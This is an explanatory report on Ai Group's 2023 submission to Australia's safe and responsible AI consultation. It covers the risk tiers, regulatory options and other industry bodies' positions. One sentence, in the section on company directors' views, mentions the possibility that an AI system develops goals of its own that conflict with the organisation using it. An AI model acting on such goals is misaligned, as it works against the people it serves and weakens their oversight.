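# The Australian Industry Group's 2023 submission on Safe and Responsible AI in Australia

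## The 2023 consultation and who Ai Group speaks for

The Australian Industry Group (Ai Group) is a national employer association. The "Ai" stands for Australian Industry, not artificial intelligence. In June 2023, the Australian Government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the department) opened a public consultation on whether the country needed new rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and Ai Group responded. Australia had no law written specifically for AI at the time, but many general laws already applied to businesses using it, and much of the consultation was about whether those laws were enough. An employer group could have argued for anything from leaving the law unchanged to passing a single AI statute.

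### Ai Group and its members

Much of Ai Group's work has little to do with technology. It represents employers in workplace relations, the Australian term for the law and bargaining around pay, conditions and disputes at work. In August 2023, for example, it intervened when an education union applied to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, for a new kind of bargaining authorisation. Ai Group (2023) told the Commission that it and its partner organisations together represented more than 60,000 businesses employing more than a million staff, so its own membership is smaller than that. It also trains managers, helps firms meet their legal obligations and lobbies on energy, trade and tax.

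Ai Group grew out of manufacturing, which it still calls its core. Its *Submission to the Employment White Paper* (2022) also lists members in construction, engineering, transport and logistics, retail and labour hire, and the association has technology and defence members too. Members range from large international companies to family-run small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs).

Judging by the sector mix, most members probably use AI rather than build it. A food manufacturer or trucking company typically gets its AI as part of rostering, payroll or recruitment software that another company wrote. *Australia's AI Action Plan* (2020), Ai Group's submission to an earlier consultation, supports this inference. It reports that businesses had trouble getting experienced workers to trust data over intuition, getting people used to chatbots, and justifying the expense, which are problems of buying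 AI rather than building it. Some smaller firms were modernising their factories without using the fashionable labels for it, and others had not started.

In AI regulation, a developer is a company that builds an AI system and a deployer is a company that uses one. The difference matters for Ai Group because a deployer can be held responsible for the behaviour of software whose inner workings it has never seen.

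### What the department asked

The Minister for Industry and Science, Ed Husic, released *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, a discussion paper by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2023), on 1 June 2023. In the accompanying media release, *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic said that Australia already had some safeguards and that it was appropriate to consider whether they were fit for purpose. The department cited the impact of ChatGPT, which had been public for about six months, and invited views on voluntary measures, enforceable ones, or both.

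The department wanted to increase the use of AI as well as prevent harm. According to DLA Piper's *AI in Australia* (2023), a law firm's guide to the paper, the department attributed Australia's low rate of AI adoption mainly to a lack of public and industry trust. On that view, good rules would lead more businesses to use AI, which is a more appealing argument to an employer association than the usual case for regulation.

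The Australian Government (2023) described the consultation's aim as finding gaps in existing "governance", which it defined broadly to include regulations, standards, tools, principles and business practices. The consultation excluded AI's effects on the labour market and skills, national security, intellectual property and purely military uses. It therefore did not cover whether AI will replace workers, the question employers are most often asked about AI, but it did cover how employers use AI on workers and job applicants.

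The paper had 20 questions. *Mind the Gap* (2023), a note from another law firm, Cornwalls, reproduces them in full. Question 2 asked which AI risks existing regulation did not cover. Question 8 asked when generic solutions work best and when technology-specific ones do. Question 10 asked whether some high-risk applications should be banned completely. The last seven questions were about a risk-based approach, meaning rules that get stricter as the potential harm from a use of AI increases. Question 16 asked whether this approach suited some organisations better than others, depending on their size and resources, which gave anyone representing small firms an obvious opportunity to comment. Question 20 asked whether the approach should be voluntary or mandatory, and whether it should apply to developers, deployers or both.

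The Department of Industry, Science and Resources first set a closing date of 26 July 2023, then extended it to 4 August. It received 510 submissions and, according to its *Published responses*, made 448 of them public. The rest were submitted privately.

### Existing law and the range of options

The department started from the position that Australian law already covered much of AI. Much of that law is technology-neutral, meaning it applies whatever technology a business uses. The Privacy Act 1988, for example, governs personal information used to train a model. DLA Piper cites Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that the privacy regulator found had breached the Act by scraping people's biometric information from the internet. The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading conduct, and regulators had already used it against businesses whose automated systems misled customers. Anti-discrimination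 law can provide a remedy when an AI-driven process treats someone unfairly because of a protected attribute such as sex or race.

Other statutes cover a single sector. *An AI balancing act* (Mellis and Thomas, 2023), a two-part commentary from the law firm MinterEllison, gives the example of the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989, which applies to software that functions as a medical device. The only general instrument aimed at AI itself was the 2019 AI Ethics Framework, a set of eight voluntary principles for businesses.

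DLA Piper's lawyers saw two weaknesses in this arrangement. First, the law mostly dealt with harm after it had happened, because no enforceable rules governed how companies built or released AI systems. Second, a person who cannot find out how a system reached a decision will struggle to show that the decision was unlawful. Either weakness could amount to a regulatory gap, meaning a harm that existing law does not cover, or covers without a workable means of enforcement.

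The department listed many options for filling such gaps, and Mellis and Thomas go through them in the second part of their commentary. Legislation and bans place enforceable duties on businesses, while public education and voluntary codes of conduct do not. Many of the other options could be voluntary or compulsory, including testing schemes and notices telling people that a system uses AI. An industry code can carry penalties if Parliament gives it legal backing, an arrangement known as co-regulation. Technical standards, the specifications that experts agree on through bodies such as Standards Australia, are voluntary until a law adopts them, so a respondent could favour standards without saying whether it wanted more law.

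### The draft risk tiers

The paper included a possible draft of a three-tier, risk-based framework. The table follows King & Wood Mallesons' *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, a law firm's briefing for clients.

| Tier | Impact | What an organisation would have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor: limited, reversible or brief | Basic self-assessment, general explanation, user training | Email spam filter |
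| Medium | High: ongoing and difficult to reverse | Comprehensive self-assessment, plain-language notices, additional risk management | Software that makes a first assessment of a business borrower's creditworthiness |
| High | Very high: systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Impact assessment with peer review by outside experts, published explanations, additional risk management | Robot for medical surgery |

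Mellis and Thomas report that software for hiring and evaluating employees was in the medium tier. That placement is debatable. The definitions jump from minor impacts to high ones, so a moderate harm that wears off in a few months doesn't clearly fit any tier, and a single rejected job application might be that kind of harm. The harm looks worse if every large employer in town buys the same software and it rejects the same person each time.

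The duties could include impact assessments, notices, human sign-off on some decisions, explanations, training, and monitoring with records, each light or heavy depending on the tier. North (2023), in *Calculated risk*, an article from the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, notes that the department conceded that human oversight may be too burdensome where a system makes decisions at scale. The department had modelled its draft on the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal. North points out that the European version had a fourth category, for uses so dangerous that the law would ban them. The Australian draft had no such category, and the department left open whether to ban any uses.

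None of this settled what legal form the rules would take. A company could apply the three tiers voluntarily, a workplace regulator could write them into rules for employers, or Parliament could enact them for the whole economy. Support for a "risk-based approach" is therefore weak evidence of whether an organisation supports or opposes new AI law.

### Four ways to regulate one hiring tool

King & Wood Mallesons told clients that the main choice was between a dedicated AI law and general laws, "existing or enhanced". That distinction is too coarse to identify what an employer association wanted, because it groups leaving the law alone with amending it and leaves out AI rules that cover a single sector.

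In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer advertises for machine operators, gets 600 applications and buys software to rank them. The vendor trained the software on the records of people whom other factories had hired and kept, most of them men with unbroken work histories. The software has learned to mark down anyone with a career break, so it rejects many women even though it does not use applicants' sex.

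If Australia relies on existing law, Parliament changes nothing, though regulators might publish guidance. The manufacturer would still be regulated. Ai Group's *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024) lists the laws that employers already work under, including anti-discrimination, work health and safety, and workplace surveillance statutes. A woman whom the software rejects could lodge a discrimination complaint, but she would have trouble proving it because she doesn't know that the software penalises career breaks, and the manufacturer may not know either. Australian law prohibits indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking requirement unreasonably disadvantages one group. But UNSW Allens Hub's *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023), a submission by legal academics, argued that organisations could often escape the accusation because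 the drafters of these laws were thinking about human prejudice, not bad models.

Parliament could amend existing law where it falls short. It might require an employer to justify any selection method that produces very unequal results. It might also give applicants a right to ask how an automated decision was made. A government review of the Privacy Act had already recommended a similar right, along with a duty on organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in significant automated decisions. Duties like these apply to a type of decision whether or not it involves AI. They would still apply if the manufacturer had sorted its 600 applicants with a crude points formula in a spreadsheet. Crude formulas were a concern because Robodebt, the government's automated scheme for raising welfare debts, had recently produced errors on a huge scale with conventional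 programming.

**Adding AI duties sector by sector** is the first option that involves AI-specific law, meaning legislation whose duties apply because a system uses AI. A new part of employment law might require the manufacturer to test its software for bias, tell applicants about it and have a person review the rejections. A bank's lending model would come under separate rules from the financial regulator. DLA Piper's lawyers preferred a sector-based approach because banks and retailers use AI differently, but they admitted that it works poorly for general-purpose systems used in every sector.

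The label "sector-based" can mislead, though. The United Kingdom's plan at the time was also "sector-based", and North explains that it involved no AI-specific law. Existing regulators would simply keep five principles in mind when applying the rules they already had. An association that asks for sector-based regulation could mean this approach or new duties.

Another problem is deciding what counts as AI, and so whether the new duties would lapse if the manufacturer went back to its spreadsheet. Lawyers interpreted the discussion paper's definition differently. Cornwalls took it to include simple rules-based algorithms, while UNSW Allens Hub thought it left out expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules people have written.

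A standalone AI Act would cover the whole economy and assign the hiring software to a risk tier. The choice of tier matters a great deal. The department's draft put such tools at medium risk, where the manufacturer could do its own assessment. The European Union's proposed Act treated recruitment systems as high-risk, as the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) later noted.

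An employer association might see some appeal in this last route, because an Act could help firms that only use AI. It could put the testing duty on the vendor, which built the model and can examine it, so that each customer wouldn't have to try to do the same job with less information. Sector rules could do this too, but a vendor selling to factories, banks and hospitals would then face several sets of them. The drawback of an Act is that discrimination and privacy law would stay in force alongside it. The manufacturer might have to answer to both an AI regulator and a discrimination tribunal over the same rejected applicant, under rules that don't quite match, and a small firm has nobody on staff to work out the difference.

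## What Ai Group argued, from 2020 to the 2023 submission

Searches did not find the text of Ai Group's 2023 submission, so its answers to the discussion paper's questions are unknown. The submission may be one of the 62 responses that the department did not publish, or it may be public but hard to find. The law firm HSF Kramer (2023) reviewed a sample of the published responses that November and did not mention Ai Group's.

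Ai Group had already written about AI rules several times. Its fullest statement is the submission on the AI Action Plan, which Louise McGrath, its head of industry development and policy, signed on 1 December 2020. It also answered a 2022 consultation on automated decisions. The closest document in time is Ai Group's *2023-2030 Australian Cyber Security Strategy* (2023), an April 2023 submission on cyber security that covers many of the same regulatory questions. These documents are evidence of the position Ai Group brought to the 2023 consultation, but they can't establish what it wrote there, because it could have changed its mind after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

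The 2020 consultation also had a different purpose. The government was planning how to promote AI, and it asked more about barriers to adoption than about harm. An employer association asked about barriers will naturally talk about red tape, so the 2020 submission may make Ai Group look more hostile to regulation than it was.

### Regulation as a risk to investment

Ai Group's starting point in 2020 was that Australia was behind comparable countries in AI investment. It wrote that regulation "could make or break the growth of an industry" at an early stage, because strict rules could drive investors elsewhere. It wanted the government to compare any new rules with best practice overseas and with the support other countries gave their AI industries.

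This argument fits companies that develop AI better than most of Ai Group's members. An AI start-up can move to Singapore, but a food manufacturer that wants software to rank its job applicants is unlikely to relocate over the rules for that software. Members could still lose out if a foreign vendor decided Australia was too small a market to justify the compliance work. Ai Group gave no example of an AI project that regulation had driven away.

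Ai Group's main example of bad regulation was the Assistance and Access Act 2018, which lets police and intelligence agencies require technology companies to help them access encrypted communications. Ai Group complained that Parliament had rushed the law through without considering its effects on industry and others. It argued that this had reduced overseas trust in Australian products and raised fears that the law would weaken cyber security. It saw the Act as part of a habit of trying to eliminate risks instead of managing them. The Act is a good example of hurried lawmaking but a weaker guide to AI rules, because it gave the state new powers over companies' products, while the department's 2023 options were mostly about protecting people from such products.

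Ai Group accepted that some regulation was necessary. It said it was not suggesting "free rein for rogue AI operators", and that regulation had a role where the public had reasonable concerns about security, safety, privacy or the environment. But it wanted new regulatory barriers only where there were "clear net community benefits".

A net benefit test counts gains and losses for everyone, including people outside the business. In the earlier example, the hiring software marks down applicants with career breaks. A rule requiring the vendor to test for bias would cost money, but it would help women whom the software would otherwise reject. It might also help the manufacturer, since some of those women would be good machine operators. Many supporters of regulation could accept a net benefit test.

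Requiring "clear" benefits is a problem here because the vendor can estimate the cost of testing, but nobody knows how many applicants the software would reject unfairly, least of all the applicants. The requirement therefore favours whichever side can more easily produce figures, which is usually business. The reference to rogue operators doesn't help with this case either, because the vendor didn't intend the bias.

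### Sandboxes and standards

Ai Group preferred alternatives to "traditional heavy-handed regulation". One was the regulatory sandbox, a trial in which a business tests a product under the regulator's supervision, often with relaxed rules. The Australian Human Rights Commission had proposed a sandbox for testing AI's effects on human rights, and Ai Group thought the idea worth considering. It also asked for the option of a closed version, in which a business would deal one-on-one with the regulator to protect its intellectual property.

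A sandbox could work well for the hiring software. The vendor could test the software on old applications, discover the penalty for career breaks and fix it before any factory used the product. But if the sandbox were closed, vendors whose software had the same flaw might never hear about it unless the regulator published the finding. A sandbox also does nothing about vendors that stay out of it, and careless vendors are probably the least likely to volunteer.

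Ai Group was more enthusiastic about standards. It had contributed to the AI Standards Roadmap that Standards Australia released in March 2020, and it thought standards could give businesses an ethical and governance framework for AI "as opposed to requiring a regulatory approach". Taken alone, that phrase makes standards sound like a way to avoid law.

Elsewhere in the submission, however, Ai Group described regulation that "calls up" a standard, meaning the law requires businesses to follow it. Ai Group favoured this arrangement because it lets the rules respond quickly to changing markets. Experts can revise a testing method without waiting for Parliament to amend an Act. Ai Group also thought standards could sometimes work alongside regulation and at other times replace it at lower cost.

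Ai Group also complained that government agencies were increasingly writing their own rules, for example on the energy efficiency of products, when they typically lacked the technical expertise and practical experience. It preferred the consensus process used for Australian standards, where industry and others negotiate the text. For international standards, it wanted public funding for Australian participation and an "Australian filter" before adoption, partly because particular interests might have too much influence over the international process.

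The filter is in some tension with Ai Group's request, in the same submission, for internationally consistent AI policy, regulation and standards. Every local change to an international standard gives exporters and foreign vendors another difference to deal with. The worry about particular interests also applies within Australia. A large software company can spare an engineer for committee meetings, but a 15-person factory usually can't, and job applicants have no obvious representative.

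### Overlapping rules and new regulators

Ai Group listed more than a dozen government consultations and initiatives that might affect AI, on subjects including online safety, product safety, critical infrastructure, foreign investment and human rights. Some had similar deadlines at the end of 2020. Ai Group feared "fragmented and conflicting regulation or legislation". It also asked whether agencies assessing a proposed rule checked if it would undercut the government's programs to encourage AI investment.

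Ai Group also suggested reviewing the regulatory obstacles to AI in each sector. In its 2023 gap analysis, the department looked for the opposite problem, harms that the law did not cover. A single review could look for both problems, and might well find them in the same statute.

The complaint about overlap is reasonable, but it does not settle whether Australia needed AI-specific law. The government could respond to a dozen overlapping processes by not adding another, or by putting the main AI duties in one place, which is part of the case for a standalone AI Act.

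Ai Group leaned towards coordination without a new regulator. It proposed a national forum, or a national body that would inform the work of existing bodies. The possible agenda was broad for an employer association and included economic disruption, existential threats and transhumanism (using technology to take people beyond their biological limits).

A footnote in the submission gives the clearest account of what would persuade Ai Group to accept a regulator with real powers. Ai Group had previously cautioned against giving a new body functions that existing bodies already had. It said the government could consider a new body if nobody had the function and it served a clearly stated purpose. The government should then weigh the long-term costs and benefits to the community, whether the response was proportionate, and the effects on global competitiveness and business investment. Two of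 these four criteria are mainly about business, but none rules out a regulator.

### What held businesses back

In 2020, Ai Group acknowledged that its evidence on adoption was anecdotal. Some of the anecdotes came from its 2019 report on businesses, especially manufacturers, that were moving to "Industry 4.0", meaning production that relies on connected machines, data and automation. Others were about digital technology in general. Ai Group claimed only that the problems they described were arguably transferable to AI "to some extent".

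Small firms in particular didn't know where to start. They lacked the time to work out which technologies were relevant to them, and they first wanted to see what others in their industry were doing. Even interested firms struggled to develop and carry out a business case, which Ai Group attributed partly to a lack of skills. Some companies had collected plenty of data but weren't sure what to do with it or who owned it. Others had systems that didn't work together and had to buy middleware, software that passes data between them. Businesses of every size thought they were beginners, however much they had already done.

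These anecdotes include almost no complaints about regulation, partly because Ai Group put them under a heading for other barriers. But the submission has no similar set of anecdotes about firms that gave up on AI because of the law. Its case against over-regulation was based on general reasoning and the encryption example.

By April 2023 Ai Group had better data, though still not about AI. Nearly 1,200 businesses, mostly manufacturers and related firms, had completed its online self-assessment since 2018, and only 30% of industrial businesses reported having the digital skills they needed across the organisation. Results were similar for businesses of all sizes. Unwillingness to spend doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because 56% of businesses in a separate survey planned to increase their technology investment in 2023 and only 5% planned to cut it.

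Ai Group's direct survey evidence on AI came after the consultation. *Inquiry into the Digital Transformation of Workplaces* (2024), its submission to a parliamentary committee, includes results from that year's survey of employers. The most common barrier was a poor understanding of what AI could do for the business (63%), followed by skills gaps (53%) and leaders' own skills (41%). On a separate question, 41% of businesses reported that they were not yet engaging with AI. Several small firms were holding off because the technology was changing so fast that anything they bought might soon be obsolete.

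These results fit the 2020 anecdotes quite well. They suggest that keeping regulation light would alone have done little for a typical Ai Group member. The association's other requests in 2020 addressed the problem more directly, including subsidised cadetships, short courses for existing workers, and skilled migrants to fill immediate gaps.

### Whether rules could increase adoption

The department's view that low trust was slowing adoption had outside support. In its *HTI Submission to the DISR Discussion Paper*, the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney welcomed the idea that well-considered regulation could build public trust and so let the economy benefit from AI. If that is right, Ai Group's investment argument leaves out part of the effect of regulation, because a rule that deters some developers could still increase the number of businesses and customers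 willing to use AI products.

Ai Group accepted parts of this reasoning. When it complained about the encryption law, it assumed that legislation can change how much people trust a product. It also wanted a better mix of standards and regulation, partly to raise consumer confidence.

The trust argument is strongest where a wary person can refuse to use the AI. A customer who distrusts a bank's chatbot can change banks, so the bank has a reason to want rules that reassure people. An applicant for a factory job can't refuse the ranking software without giving up the chance at the job, so the manufacturer may buy it even if applicants dislike it.

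Rules could still help by reassuring the manufacturer. A firm that doesn't know where to start and has no time to evaluate software would find it easier to choose among products that had all passed a compulsory test. A voluntary standard with certification might provide the same reassurance more cheaply, as Ai Group would presumably have argued, but only if enough vendors got certified.

Trust would not solve the skills problem, however, since managers who can't see a use for AI won't buy it just because it is safe.

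### Opposition or a burden of proof

Ai Group's 2020 submission, made before the discussion paper, did not rule out AI-specific law but put the burden of proof on whoever proposed a new rule. The proposer would have to identify a problem, explain why existing law and lighter measures were not enough, and show that the benefits to the community exceeded the costs.

Ai Group took a similar line in its response to a 2022 consultation on AI and automated decision-making. The consultation, which ran from 17 March to 20 May, covered how regulation could help businesses use these technologies responsibly (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2022). In its summary of the response, Ai Group asked the government to establish the "material issues and underlying causes (if any)" before assessing the costs and benefits of different options. The words "if any" suggest that Ai Group was not yet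 convinced there was a problem to solve.

A year later, Ai Group agreed that more frequent and more sophisticated cyber attacks justified updating the regulations, and it saw a place for legislation that made core security practices compulsory. It still warned that legislation dates quickly and that over-regulation stifles innovation. But the example shows that its burden of proof could be met, at least for a threat already hurting its own members. Harm from AI often falls on other people, such as rejected applicants, so members have less reason to ask for rules against it.

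In its cyber submission, Ai Group opposed a specific duty on company directors to manage cyber risk, because directors already had a general duty of care and diligence under the Corporations Act. By the same reasoning, an AI rule against biased hiring would be unnecessary because discrimination law already covers it. This reasoning holds only if people can enforce the general law, which is doubtful in the hiring case. Ai Group also wanted the scope of compulsory incident reporting to depend mainly on systemic risk and compliance costs. This resembles a risk-based approach, although the subject was cyber attacks.

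Ai Group did not apply the same burden of proof to subsidies and regulation. In 2020 it supported public money for business research because other people benefit from the knowledge without paying for it, so a business left to itself will do too little research. By the same reasoning, a business left to itself will spend too little on preventing bias in a model if that bias harms other people. Ai Group did not extend the argument to regulation.

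Ai Group's criteria would probably favour narrow rules over broad ones. Someone proposing bias tests for hiring software could point to one kind of harm and one weakness in enforcement. Someone proposing a standalone AI Act would have to show benefits across the whole economy and explain why the Act would not duplicate privacy, consumer and discrimination law.

The European Union had not yet proposed its AI Act when Ai Group wrote its 2020 submission. By the time of the discussion paper in mid-2023, the European and British plans took opposite approaches, so "global best practice" could support either one. Ai Group's priorities seem to have changed less. In October 2024 it was still asking for a balance between innovation and public safety that did not overburden companies, especially SMEs, so its 2023 submission is unlikely to have departed sharply from its earlier position.

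## How other industry bodies answered the same questions

Six other national bodies, representing business, technology, communications, company directors and payments, all wanted the government to start with existing law, and none asked for a standalone AI Act. They disagreed more about how to judge risk and whether Australia needed a new expert body. Their submissions show which positions were normal for an Australian business group in 2023, but can't establish what Ai Group wrote.

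### Whether existing law was enough

The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (ACCI) is a general business lobby like Ai Group. Its members are the state and territory chambers of commerce and more than 70 industry associations. In its *Response to the ‘Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Australia’ discussion* (2023), ACCI marked two of the department's options, new AI laws and prohibitions, "Not supported at this stage". It thought certification and accreditation were inappropriate for now, and it wanted technical standards and industry codes to stay voluntary. It would support "guardrails" if someone identified a risk and consultation with industry showed that they were appropriate.

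The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's main evidence was that its members had not raised specific concerns about existing regulation, apart from areas such as privacy that the government was already reviewing. The concerns it meant were business problems, such as compliance difficulties and ambiguity, so this evidence would not include a rejected job applicant's complaint.

The Business Council of Australia, which represents many of the country's largest companies, made a more detailed case. It later also sent its submission to a state parliamentary committee for the *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023). In its view, the gap was in guidance, because businesses and regulators didn't know how existing laws applied to AI. "The problem is not that there are no laws", it wrote. It divided the concerns about generative AI into training data, users' requests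 and the system's outputs, and argued that existing laws already dealt with all three.

However, the Business Council of Australia itself wrote that regulators had little expertise in AI, which is a reason to doubt they could enforce existing law well.

The Tech Council of Australia, which represents more than 160 technology companies, cited the Therapeutic Goods Administration's (TGA) guidance on medical software as an example of a regulator already clarifying the rules for AI. According to the Business Council, the TGA had explicitly excluded AI from that guidance. If so, the Tech Council overestimated what the guidance covers, and its example supports the Business Council's complaint about missing guidance.

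The Tech Council made its point about the TGA in its *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), an October submission to the same state committee. Its earlier submission to the department used some of the same wording, judging by the quotations in a news report, InnovationAus' *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act*. The Tech Council was more willing than ACCI to identify problems with the law. It told the committee that Australia hadn't settled who was responsible when several companies contributed to an AI system, and that privacy and copyright law were out of date.

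Some of the reform the Tech Council had in mind would not make the law stricter. InnovationAus reports that the council, whose members include Google and Microsoft, considered Australian copyright law among the most stringent in the world and a possible obstacle to training AI models locally.

The remaining bodies wanted the government to look for gaps in the law before legislating. Communications Alliance's members include telecommunications carriers, internet providers and platforms. Its *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023) suggested checking whether the law divided responsibility properly between developers and deployers, whether it prevented or limited unlawful uses, and whether people affected by AI could understand and challenge decisions, a test the hiring software would probably fail.

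In its *Safe and responsible AI Discussion Paper* (2023) submission, the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) wanted the government to review and update existing law before considering AI-specific law. If gaps remained, it said, evidence should guide the new approach. It also argued that directors' general duty of care already required them to manage AI risks, much as Ai Group had argued about cyber security that April. The AICD took unfamiliar risks seriously, including the possibility that an AI system would develop goals of its own that conflicted with those of the organisation using it. But it cautioned against Australia moving ahead of other countries while no overseas framework had wide support.

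The Australian Payments Network (AusPayNet), which sets standards for the payments industry, wrote in its 2023 submission, *Consultation Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, that the industry had used AI safely for years under existing legislation alone, for example to detect fraud. This is decent evidence about payments but weak evidence about the rest of the economy. Banks have specialist regulators and a strong financial reason to fix a bad fraud model, while a factory may never find out that its hiring software rejected good machine operators. AusPayNet itself thought it likely that many organisations lacked the knowledge or tools to meet even their existing obligations when using AI.

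Like business groups, the Law Council of Australia, the national body for the legal profession, wanted evidence before new law, but it drew a firmer conclusion in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. Where existing law proved insufficient, it wanted a precautionary approach that included new targeted legislation if necessary, and it did not think a voluntary code would be enough.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a gap. In the Human Technology Institute's submission, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023) agreed with the business groups that existing law applied to AI. But they also saw a possible gap where a regulator couldn't obtain information about an AI system, or where the penalty was too small to deter a company from causing large-scale harm. By this definition, a complete list of the laws that apply to AI would not show that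 the law had few gaps.

In its 2020 and 2022 submissions, Ai Group asked for proof of a problem before new regulation. That position is closest to that of the bodies that wanted a gap analysis, but the submissions don't show what Ai Group would have accepted as proof in August 2023.

### Whether to pass a standalone AI Act

The Business Council of Australia thought a single Act was "unlikely to be effective or efficient", because the technologies and their uses were too varied. It expected such a law to cover more than Parliament intended and to conflict with existing rules. It said regulatory uncertainty in the European Union (EU) had already stopped major businesses from launching some products there. It also cited research finding that the EU's data protection law had harmed innovation and competition, especially among smaller firms. That research is relevant to an association with many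 small members, but it concerns a privacy law. The EU's AI Act was not yet in force, so nobody could measure its effects.

The Business Council and the Tech Council of Australia both stressed how much Australia could lose by getting regulation wrong, and cited an estimate that generative AI could add up to $115 billion to the economy by 2030. The Tech Council gave this as an annual gain, while the Business Council left out "a year". The estimate comes from a report the Tech Council produced with Microsoft. It forecasts what AI might be worth and doesn't show how much of that value Australia would lose under an AI Act.

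The Tech Council's best-known argument compared AI to manufacturing. It said Australia has no single Act for manufacturing because factories make very different products for very different settings, and that a single Act for AI would be "counterproductive" for the same reasons. The comparison is a good argument against a statute that sets detailed rules for every use of AI, but a weaker one against a short Act with a few common duties, because manufacturers already have to follow economy-wide laws on consumer protection and workplace safety.

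CHOICE, a consumer advocacy group, thought product law was incomplete. In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023), it asked for a general safety provision in the Australian Consumer Law to stop unsafe AI systems before they reached the market.

Communications Alliance called general AI legislation "premature" and warned against rushing into new laws for individual sectors. It noted that European lawmakers had to amend their draft AI law to cover large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and took this as a sign that laws about a specific technology need constant updating. The Law Council of Australia also opposed a comprehensive Act but supported new targeted laws, so an organisation that opposes a standalone Act does not necessarily oppose all AI-specific law.

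The Human Technology Institute did recommend an "Australian AI Act", but not the kind that the business groups were criticising. Davis and colleagues explicitly rejected "a single statute that attempts to be a comprehensive source" of AI obligations, and they did not want Australia to copy the text or structure of the European law. They proposed framework legislation, which would do four main things:

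- introduce reforms to other laws that earlier government reviews had recommended
- define key terms, such as what counts as "reasons" for a decision made with AI
- establish an independent AI Commissioner
- let the minister make rules, for example to create a framework for checking private companies' AI systems.

Under this proposal, discrimination law would still decide whether the manufacturer had treated the rejected applicant unlawfully. If another law gave her a right to an explanation, the Act could clarify what explanation she was entitled to. A business group might still object to the minister's power to make rules, because an Act that imposed few duties at first could become much more demanding without parliament voting on another bill.

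ACCI was open to something closer to a comprehensive law. It expected AI-specific regulation to duplicate existing rules, but made an exception for regulation designed to consolidate the parts of those rules that dealt with AI. It wanted thorough consultation first on whether consolidation was feasible.

CHOICE went furthest, calling for economy-wide legislation that would require AI systems to be safe, fair, reliable, transparent and accountable, and would ban some harmful uses. It argued that a business could avoid sector rules by designing its practices to fall outside them. Its survey of 1,087 households found that 71% of consumers were concerned about the use of their data in automated decisions. This shows public unease, but it doesn't show that a standalone Act is the best response.

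Individual companies were not always as cautious as the associations. According to HSF Kramer, OpenAI recommended developing registration and licensing requirements for future generations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many AI products depend. National Australia Bank supported specific AI regulation, but only to close material gaps. OpenAI's recommendation goes well beyond anything ACCI would accept, though licensing might also benefit an established developer by making it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

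Ai Group's submissions from before the consultation don't settle where it would have stood on a standalone Act.

### How to judge risk

Several associations supported a risk-based approach but criticised the department's draft tiers.

The Business Council of Australia objected to putting automated vehicles in the top tier, because mines and farms had operated them safely for years away from public roads. A driverless truck can also keep a worker out of a dangerous place, so requiring human intervention might defeat its purpose. At the low-risk end of the scale, the Business Council couldn't see what harm the government would prevent by training people to play chess against a computer. These are good objections to the examples, but the government could answer them by defining the uses more precisely.

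AusPayNet argued that a single risk category for facial recognition would make little sense, because the technology is less risky when used to authorise someone's mobile payment than when used to monitor a crowd. It said three risk tiers would be easy to understand but might hold back some useful applications. It also warned that a duty to publish explanations could increase harm, since criminals could use details of a fraud detection system to avoid it. AusPayNet wanted each sector's regulator to advise on risks in context, guided by principles that applied across all sectors.

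Communications Alliance proposed judging AI by its purpose instead of the activity it performs. This might help because a company could use the same method of ranking people to decide who gets a job interview or who gets a discount voucher. But "purpose" has to mean the kind of decision being made, not the company's intentions, because a manufacturer that intends to find good machine operators can still use biased hiring software.

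Communications Alliance also thought the law shouldn't restrict using AI to do something that would be legal by other means. Its example was the European proposal to ban AI that manipulates people subliminally in harmful ways, when gambling advertisements may do much the same without AI. This is a fair test of consistency, but it doesn't account for scale, since many employers can buy the same flawed program.

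Davis and colleagues wanted regulators to consider both the severity and likelihood of a harm, and to base the assessment on people's legal rights. Racial discrimination in a home loan application would count as more severe than an unwanted soft drink advertisement. They also wanted responsibility to fall on whoever had the knowledge and influence to control the risk. For bias in the hiring software, that would often be the vendor, although the manufacturer decides how much weight to give the rankings. The Tech Council of Australia emphasised the deployer's role, noting that one company could develop a system for a good purpose and another could deploy it irresponsibly. Most Ai Group members are likely to be deployers, so they have reason to be wary of that emphasis.

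The industry bodies also disagreed about whether a business should tell people when it uses AI. The Business Council predicted that people would ignore the notices, as they do with website cookie notices, and argued that a flawed decision is equally flawed whether a person or a machine makes it. Communications Alliance also worried about notice fatigue but thought transparency deserved attention at this early stage. Communications Alliance has the better argument in the hiring case, where a notice would at least tell the applicant that software had ranked her.

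The Business Council's argument about testing for bias was stronger. To check whether software disadvantages people with disabilities, a vendor needs to know which applicants have a disability, but privacy law restricts the collection of such data and the government was asking businesses to hold less of it. A duty to test would therefore need rules on what data a company may use and how long the company may keep it.

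Ai Group had commented on risk mainly in relation to cyber security, so its view of the draft AI tiers is unknown.

### Whether to create a new central body

The Business Council and Communications Alliance thought regulators were short of AI expertise, and the Tech Council wanted experts to help regulators build it. The table shows the different remedies they proposed.

| Organisation | New body | Role |
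|---|---|---|
| ACCI | None | Existing regulators assess risks in their sectors; governments share more information |
| Business Council of Australia | Temporary taskforces | Experts from regulators, business and universities write guidance for one sector |
| Tech Council of Australia, as InnovationAus reports | Expert advisory body, temporary or ongoing | Helps regulators interpret existing law |
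| Communications Alliance | Permanent "AI capacity unit" | Advises regulators, coordinates policy and research, helps organisations manage risk |
| AICD | None proposed | Government coordinates AI, data and cyber policy |
| AusPayNet | None proposed | Sector regulators apply shared principles |
| Davis and colleagues | AI Commissioner | Gives independent advice and monitors new risks |
| CHOICE | AI Commissioner | Investigates, seeks civil and criminal penalties, and intervenes against harmful systems |

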